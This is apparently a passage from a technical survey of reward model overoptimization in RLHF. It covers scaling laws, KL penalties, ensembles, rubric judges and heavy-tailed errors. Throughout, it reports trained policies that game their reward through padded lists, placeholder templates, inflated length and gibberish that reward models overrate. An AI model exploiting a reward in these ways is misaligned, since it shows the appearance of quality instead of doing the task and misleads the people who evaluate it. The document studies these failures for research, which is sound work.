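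Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This result was less expected, since a more capable policy might find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from better answers. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about whether much larger policies would exploit a proxy faster.

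### KL divergence and the effect of a penalty

KL divergence is a good measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare two, because it counts every change to the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose a policy learns to begin every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference policy used once in a thousand answers. If nothing else changes, the policy is 6.9 nats from the reference policy, further than best-of-1,000 sampling, even though its answers are no better. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour drastically while adding few nats.

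When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

They also varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy, which early stopping could also achieve. But at equal distance, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold.

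This result is one of the less secure ones. leogao reported that the team had replicated it in other environments but had also seen it disappear with other training settings. Whether a penalty can in principle prevent a collapse depends on the tails of the reward model's error distribution.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

A developer can also stop before the peak, collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

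k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gain from a single round over the same distance. It doesn't change the α term, so on their interpretation it reduces extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. With the invented coefficients above, four rounds would raise the gain at 55 nats from 0.89 to 2.12.

Taken literally, the formula implies that k rounds multiply both the best distance and the gain at that distance by k, because each round starts afresh with a reward model as useful as the first. Real gains can't keep growing like that, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

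Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplying new labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. After one round, gold scores dropped below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at high KL divergence. The best method trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its initial state each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

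Part of the benefit came from having more comparisons, since the best method accumulated them. But reward models fitted only to the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round model, so newer data also helped.

Diminishing gains fit the formula because log k grows slowly: at a fixed distance, the second round should add 0.69β per unit of distance, the third 0.41β and the fourth 0.29β. There was less support for the assumption that rounds build on each other. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. However, each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, whereas the calculation divides a given distance into short stages. The experiment therefore shows that a new reward model may not fix a policy that is already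 overoptimized, but it doesn't show what would happen if each round ended before overoptimization began.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain in gold reward is proportional to

√min(log M, K)

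where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. With little optimization, K sets the limit. With more, the data set it.

They derive this from a deliberately simple model. It has a large set of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is usable with probability p. The policy may use the comparisons to choose among the usable responses, subject to two limits.

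The first is the square-root bound from KL divergence, σ√(2K), which holds however many comparisons there are.

The second comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of the others yields only the average reward. At best, the policy finds the highest-scoring response among those that are both usable and in the data, about 2pM of them. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m), so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). (The extra 1 covers prompts for which no usable response is in the data.)

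To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. This takes at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking of those responses. The policy can then pick the best usable response, subject to its KL budget. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large M and K this guarantees a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Random errors in the labels weaken the guarantee for small datasets but don't change its form.

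The formula implies that optimization should stop at a KL limit that grows like log(pM), because a smaller limit leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. It also implies steeply diminishing returns to data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 percent. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

The theory limits the gain but does not explain why gold reward falls. Its rewards are independent, so there are no features to extrapolate from. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, so a response outside the data gets only an average score. Optimizing this proxy harder eventually stops raising gold reward but never lowers it. Gold reward falls only if the proxy scores unfamiliar responses too highly, as the two-feature model did for very detailed answers.

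Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed policy and paired them, which gave 300,000 comparisons, then fitted proxies to between 600 and 300,000 of these. They ran best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain. They also tested exponential tilting on the same answers. They then fitted straight lines to the highest gains against √log M, log M, √M and M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each line explains, for four of the ten settings.

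| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, and about a third of them differed from the exact ones.

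The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √log M from log M, since the two correlate at about 0.999 over this range. For the smallest proxy, no test found a significant difference, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured √log M. The case for the square root therefore rests partly on the theory, which assumes normal rewards. That assumption was only roughly true here, since the gold scores leaned toward low values for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

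The experiment did not use reinforcement learning or human labels. Its largest selection size, best-of-8,192, reaches only about 8 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. If the gold reward for a well-trained proxy was still rising at that point, the experiment understated the highest gain that proxy could produce. The square-root law describes selection among a fixed policy's answers, and reinforcement learning may reach parts of the curve that this experiment could not.

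### Checklists graded by a language model

The same divergence appears in rubric-based reinforcement learning, where the proxy isn't fitted to preference labels. Each prompt comes with a checklist of criteria, such as "well-organized" or a fact that the answer should include. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

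In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on medical checklists with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 medical prompts from another source, with criteria written by physicians. The training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers, and Sonnet's score served as the gold score.

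Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The gold score of a second policy, trained on science questions, fell further, from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain this, because it would shift one curve up or down without making the gold score fall as the other rises. The curves could diverge if the stronger judge became less reliable as the style of the answers changed, and the scores alone don't rule that out. But the answers themselves suggest a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. On the science questions, every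 late answer ran to the length limit. When the training judge made errors, it was also almost always too lenient. On the medical prompts at step 600, it accepted the answer and the stronger judge rejected it for 41.5 percent of all graded criteria. The reverse happened for only 2.5 percent.

To reduce the reward for such templates, Yang and colleagues removed about half of each checklist's criteria at random at every training step. This raised the gold score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science. Peak scores changed less, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. With one run per setting, the medical difference could easily be chance. Removing 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none, perhaps because the rest no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

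A stronger judge fixes only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. The judge can wrongly mark a criterion as met, or the checklist can omit something important. In the paper's experiments, stronger judges made far fewer errors of the first kind, but still made some. When the checklist omitted important failures, judges that used it preferred the trained policy, while judges without a checklist preferred the policy before training.

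## Equally accurate reward models that fail differently

Two reward models trained on the same preference labels, differing only in random seed, will be about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. They will still score some outputs differently, and optimizing against each can produce a different policy. Comparing such models helps separate exploits that depend on the seed from those that come from the data.

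### Many weightings fit the same labels

A training procedure suffers from *underspecification* when it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently from one another on other data. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

Two invented reward models show how a negligible difference in scoring can end up deciding which outputs optimization favors. Each output has a quality q, which is +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is incorrect, with equal chance, and a formality f, which is standard normal and independent of q. Model A scores outputs by q + 0.1f, and model B by q − 0.1f. Both models practically always score a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, because formality would have to differ by 20 standard deviations to reverse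 the ranking. Labels that compare correct answers with incorrect ones therefore fit A and B equally well. Under the reference policy, the two scores correlate at 0.98.

Now tilt the policy toward A. Correct answers replace incorrect ones, so the variance of q shrinks, while the variance of f stays at 1. The correlation between the scores under the tilted policy is

(Var(q) − 0.01) / (Var(q) + 0.01)

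It drops to 0.75 at β = 2 and to about zero at β = 3, which takes only 0.7 nats, and then approaches −1. Once optimization has made nearly every answer correct, the remaining variation is variation that the labels did not determine, and the only way to raise A's score is to lower B's.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for this divergence in real reward models. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same task data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on held-out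 comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. For assistant dialogues, the figures were 69.2 percent and 0.6 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model pick the best of n summaries and asked the others to score its choice. For the largest models, the average scores rose by these amounts over a single random summary:

| n | Model that picked the summary | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
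|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

When one reward model picked the best of n summaries, scores from models with different pretraining rose about 76 percent as much as its own at every n, and scores from models with the same pretraining rose about 89 percent as much. The regressional identity predicts a constant share if each model's individual errors behave like normal noise. Because the other models' scores kept rising, these results show a smaller gain than the first model's scores indicated, but no harm. The models disagreed much more about which summary was best. Out of 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining picked the same one 40 percent of the time, and two with the same pretraining did so 57 percent of the time.

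Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models' scores. The correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was substantially lower between models with different pretraining seeds. The effect of the pretraining seed means that how a reward model extrapolates depends partly on features it learned before it was trained on any preference labels.

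### How an ensemble combines scores

If each model has its own errors, a developer can fit several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a constant times the variance between the models' scores. The variance penalty lowers the score of any output the models disagree about.

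The last two rules need scores on a common scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each model's scores for a prompt can all shift by a different constant, which would make the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented these shifts by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Suppose five reward models score three answers to a question. Model 1 overrates an off-topic answer by 5 points, an error the other four don't share. All five learned from their shared training data to overrate lists, and they overrate a padded list by 2 points. The variance penalty has a constant of 0.5.

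| Answer | True reward | Member 1 | Members 2 to 5 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Padded list | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Member 1 scores the off-topic answer highest. All three ensemble rules rank that answer last, but they still rank the padded list first, and the members all give that list the same score. The mean offers weaker protection than the other two rules because a large enough error by one member can change the ranking. If member 1 overrated the off-topic answer by 11 points, that answer's mean score would be 2.2, above the correct answer's mean. Its minimum would stay at 0, but under the minimum rule, a single member that underrates a good answer can keep it from being chosen.

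Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit of averaging in terms of the correlation ρ between members' errors. If all J members have the same error variance, averaging them reduces that variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than two.

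They also prove that the members' scores cannot reveal a shared error. If the true quality of each output were higher by some amount h and every member's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between members. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the outputs against an outside standard. If that standard is a noisy judge, its noise looks exactly like an error that all members share.

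*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), gives a more optimistic theorem. As an ensemble gains members, the true reward of a policy optimized against their mean approaches that of a policy optimized against the true reward. The gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of members. The theorem assumes that all rewards are bounded, that the members are independent draws, and that their errors average to zero for every output. A bias the members learn from common data violates the last assumption, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave that case to future work.

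With a fixed KL budget, averaging reward models can even push a shared error further. In the two-feature reward model, detail helps up to a point and then does harm. If each of five such models also gives a weight of 0.2 to an irrelevant feature of its own, their mean still gives detail a weight of 0.2 but gives each private feature only 0.04. With 25 nats, optimizing one model moves detail and its private feature to about 4.9 standard deviations each. Optimizing the mean moves each private feature to only 1.3 but moves detail to 6.4.

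If the private features are harmless, the true gain falls from 0.77 with one member to 0.25 with the ensemble. If they carry the same quadratic penalty as detail, the gain rises from −0.44 to −0.16. So the benefit of an ensemble depends on how harmful the private errors are compared with the shared ones. At a fixed β this trade-off disappears, because detail then moves equally far with one member and with the ensemble.

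### The exploits that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and graded the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data. When the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, a single model's choices beat the initial policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time on average. Picking by the mean score of five models that differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3 percent, and using five models with different pretraining raised it to 90.0 percent. Picking by the minimum score of those last five gave 88.3 percent.

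Ensembles helped in reinforcement learning, but only to a limited extent. The next table gives the larger model's scores for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models. A lower penalty weight allows more optimization.

| Reward used in training | Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
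| Mean, different pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The single model's score was already falling at a penalty weight of 0.05, while neither ensemble's score fell until the weight was lowered to 0.025. The ensemble whose models had different pretraining peaked highest and then lost much less than the other two. When that ensemble was built from the largest reward models, its score was still rising at 0.01.

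The larger reward model may have scored these policies too highly, because it was trained on the same data and could share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the policies with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference labels. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' policies above those of single models. But it revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model had, with win rates that fell as KL divergence grew.

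Eisenstein and colleagues then found five exploits in the outputs that ensembles did not prevent. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent for the ensemble and for three of its members. In summarization, the outputs doubled in length, a known error with other reward models, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. In a third task, the reward models judged only whether a summary was consistent with its source. Policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which contain fewer details that could be wrong.

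The lists are the most puzzling case. In the preference data, about 8 percent of the preferred answers were lists, and so were about 8 percent of the rejected ones. A developer who checked whether lists predicted the labels would have found almost no correlation. The preference for lists may have come from pretraining, or from a correlation that appears only after accounting for other features, such as length. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that optimization can multiply a feature sixfold even when the feature's simple correlation with the labels is close to zero.

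The members may all extrapolate in the same direction on outputs far from their training data. That would explain why they agree about outputs none of them saw in training, and it would leave a variance penalty with nothing to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples but underestimate it far from the data.

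### Better results with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that labelled the data and graded the results. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. The five members of each ensemble shared pretraining and data, and differed only in fine-tuning seed. In half the experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

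In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 percent when some were flipped. The gold score never fell as n increased if the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or penalized their variance, but it did fall with noisy labels if the ensemble used the mean.

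With PPO, optimizing the members' minimum score or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as strong, which reduced performance considerably. The variance penalty seems to have helped by making it harder for the policy to exploit individual members. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only by about 20 percent when it optimized the penalized score.

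Much of the contrast with Eisenstein and colleagues comes from what each experiment counts as an error. In the synthetic design, a bias that the proxies copy from the gold model doesn't count as an error, so the errors come from the proxies' small size, limited data and random label flips. The flips follow no pattern that every ensemble member could learn, so errors from fitting them should vary with the seed, and an ensemble can average them out. Ensembles helped more when labels were noisy, which fits this account. But human labels can contain consistent biases that every member learns.

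The amount of training also differed. Coste and colleagues usually stopped PPO after 3,000 steps, although one set of runs with a KL penalty stayed stable for 10,000. Eisenstein and colleagues ran 20,000 steps at each penalty weight, aiming to reach the highest reward available at that KL divergence.

Finally, Coste and colleagues judged success mainly by the gold score, which can stay high while an answer gets worse in ways the gold model misses. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied paragraph about terminals, runways and airlines, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about a dozen miles south. The example proves little about exploits, because a model this small would get such facts wrong without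 any optimization, but it does show that the gold score can stay stable even when a policy pads its answers with confident statements.

More varied judges don't guarantee safety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on school mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. Its reward was the average log-probability with which four language models from different developers answered "Yes" when asked to evaluate its solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. These judges differed far more than models that differ only in random seed. But one of them was the model being trained, and none was a reward model fitted to preference labels, so the result applies only loosely to reward models of that kind.

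### What held-out accuracy predicts

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimizing it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the increase in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the increase from optimizing the gold model. A low ratio means high *regret*, their term for the reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold model.

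More accurate proxies tended to achieve higher ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results. Coste and colleagues found the same with five reward models that differed only in their seed. The one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

If the only errors were normal noise, accuracy would settle the matter. Wen and colleagues write the relation between accuracy and the regressional share k as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple form:

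k = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

An accuracy of 75 percent gives k = 0.5, and 90 percent gives k = 0.90. In the best-of-n experiments, some proxy-gold pairs lay far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy. With another, it fell for nearly all of them, which normal noise can't explain. These reward models differed only in their flipped labels, so proxies with more varied origins might lie even farther from the curve.

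The choice of test pairs also matters. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer was the best predictor for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling answer was the best predictor for PPO, which pushes the policy further. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise notes that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, so accuracy on other outputs may be misleading. Wen and colleagues did not find a consistent benefit from testing on answers by the model they were about to optimize, but those answers came from the model before optimization, and PPO soon shifts the policy away from producing them.

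*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that its accuracy scores predict best-of-n performance well, but that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good performance in reinforcement learning. It advises developers to adapt the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own setup instead of using the model itself.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

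To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the reasons the models gave for their correct choices. In one example, a reward model rightly prefers a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. On the three benchmarks, 37 to 62 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20 to 40 percent for Qwen3-14B, even though the two models were similarly accurate. However, Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and judged the match, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so we can't conclude from one pair of runs that bad reasons caused the collapse.

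### Low average error and a bad policy

Fluri and colleagues show that a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but a merely low one does not. A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary answers are roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. It gives a score of 20 to one useless answer, which has a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a million. The average error is only 0.00002 points, and no realistic test set would contain the answer. Exponential tilting with β = 1 multiplies the answer's probability by about e²⁰, or 485 million, before normalization. The resulting policy gives that answer more than 99 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the reference policy.

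How low a reward model's average error must be to rule out large overratings depends on how rare the answers are that optimization can reach. To guarantee that no answer with a probability of one in a million is overrated by more than one point, the average error has to stay below one millionth of a point. A language model's individual long answers are far less probable than that, so the required error is too small for any test to confirm.

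Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a bound that contains the same difficulty. If the true and proxy rewards are both bounded, the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy is at most

C × (standard deviation of true reward) × (root-mean-square error)

where both of the last two factors are measured under the reference policy, and C depends on the strength of the KL penalty. In the example the root-mean-square error is only 0.02, but the policy loses about one point of true reward compared with ideal tilting, so C must be at least 50. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the proxy's error enters the loss through an exponential, which grows steeply as the penalty weakens.

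Real reward models make large errors far from their training data. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark can score meaningless text above good answers.

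## Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of a KL penalty

A KL penalty is the usual protection against reward-model errors far from the training data. It penalizes rare outputs, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Making a very rare output more common therefore still increases the reward net of the penalty if the reward model overrates that output enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether the penalty prevents this depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a score above x falls as x grows.

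### Light and heavy tails

A tail is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Formally, for every positive number a, e^(ax) × P(score > x) grows without limit as x increases. Tails that shrink at least as fast as some exponential are *light*.

The normal distribution has a light tail. The chance of a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean is about one in 10²³. An example of a heavy tail is a power law in which every score is at least 1 and the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. One output in a thousand then scores above 10, one in a million above 100, and one in a billion above 1,000.

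### A large gain for almost no KL divergence

Suppose the proxy reward under the reference policy follows this power law, so that its average is 1.5. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t from 1/t³ to 10/t. Scale the other outputs down to make room, and keep the relative probabilities within each group as they were. Outputs above t score 1.5t on average, so they contribute 10/t × 1.5t = 15 points, whatever the threshold. With p = 10/t and q = 1/t³,

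KL = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) × log(10t²). As the threshold t rises, 10/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the same gain requires less KL divergence. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, with no upper limit.

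Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite mean, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the reference policy. To gain about c points, the policy needs to put a probability of c/t on outputs that score above a high threshold t. This requires a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(score > t)), where P is the probability under the reference policy. In a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence goes to zero as t rises. In an exponential tail with mean 1, the logarithm equals t, so a gain of 10 points requires about 10 nats at any high threshold. In a standard normal tail, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the same gain requires more divergence as t rises.

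The result also applies to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The right next-token probabilities can therefore reweight the probabilities of finished texts in any way.

True reward hardly changes. At t = 10,000 the policy still behaves like the reference policy in 99.9 percent of cases, so a true reward between 0 and 1 can shift by at most 0.001. More generally, if the true reward has a light tail, its average approaches the reference policy's as KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when proxy reward grows without limit but true reward ends up no higher than at the start. Despite the name, the policy here stays about as good as it was and only fails to improve.

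The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. At t = 10,000 the extreme outputs have a reference probability of one in a trillion, so a training run would have to approach them gradually. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both become very large, in which case true reward could also rise.

They worry more about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. More severe exploits use more of the allowed divergence, so the policy has to diverge less elsewhere. It loses less proxy reward by giving up ordinary quality than by producing the exploits less often. They expect true reward to end near its starting level, but this argument rests on a toy model.

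A heavy tail also leaves KL-penalized reinforcement learning without an optimal policy, however strong the penalty. The usual solution, exponential tilting, divides by the average of exp(β × proxy reward), which is infinite for every positive β. Real language models have a length limit, so their scores have a maximum. Calling these scores "heavy-tailed" means that a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well up to very large values.

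### When true reward keeps rising

Now suppose the proxy is the true reward V plus an independent error X, both are light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, by contrast, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Tilting multiplies probabilities by exp(βV) × exp(βX), and since V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on V. Average true reward therefore rises with β at a rate equal to its own variance, as it would if the proxy contained no error.

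The theorem assumes that a best policy exists at every penalty strength, which requires an error tail thinner than every exponential. If the true reward V is standard normal and the error X is exponential with mean 1, the average of exp(βX) is infinite for β ≥ 1. True reward can therefore rise by only one standard deviation before there is no longer a best policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error's tail is thin enough, the average true reward V of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than V's, that average returns to the reference level. The score is the sum of V and an independent error, so in the heavy-tailed case a very high score almost always comes from a very large error and gives almost no information about V.

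Both threshold results need independence, and so does the theorem about weakening the penalty. The construction of cheap extreme rewards doesn't.

In real reward models, the error is probably not independent of the true reward. In the two-feature reward model, the error is 0.05s² plus a constant and has a light tail, yet true reward fell far below its starting level. The error and the true reward both depended on the amount of detail, so raising the error lowered the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

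Even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward, stricter selection may not keep raising true reward. In one counterexample, true reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then nearly always come from mediocre outputs with large errors, so even the strictest selection leaves average true reward no higher than about 1.

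### Measuring the tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 7B-chat had written.

The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls, was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's texts because Llama is a much more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

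Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its probability under Llama was only about e^−1340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by 0.026 points. If the scores are normal, a policy with the same divergence that produced only Llama's highest-scoring texts would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations. For a sequence as improbable as the one found to raise the average by one point with a divergence of 0.1 nats, it would have to score about 13,000 points above average.

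These measurements are of the proxy reward rather than its error. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the proxy heavy-tailed too. The exception is when a heavy-tailed true reward cancels the error, which Kwa and colleagues consider unusual. The evidence also covers little of the tail, since a sample of 30,000 reveals little about outputs rarer than one in 30,000, and the search tried only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Above all, nobody measured true reward, so the experiment can't show whether the error depends on it, and light tails offer no protection if it does.

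### Correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers fades only slowly when errors are normal. When the errors are independent and have heavier, power-law tails, and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the correlation turns negative.

When errors follow a power law, the average amount by which they exceed a threshold grows with the threshold. Suppose errors above any high value x average 1.67x, as they do when their density falls as x^−3.5. To score above 10, an output with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and the outputs that pass score 16.7 on average. An output with a true reward of 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass score 16.0 on average. Among the selected outputs, those with the lower true reward therefore have higher scores on average. As selection tightens, the average true reward first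 rises and then falls sharply to its level without selection.

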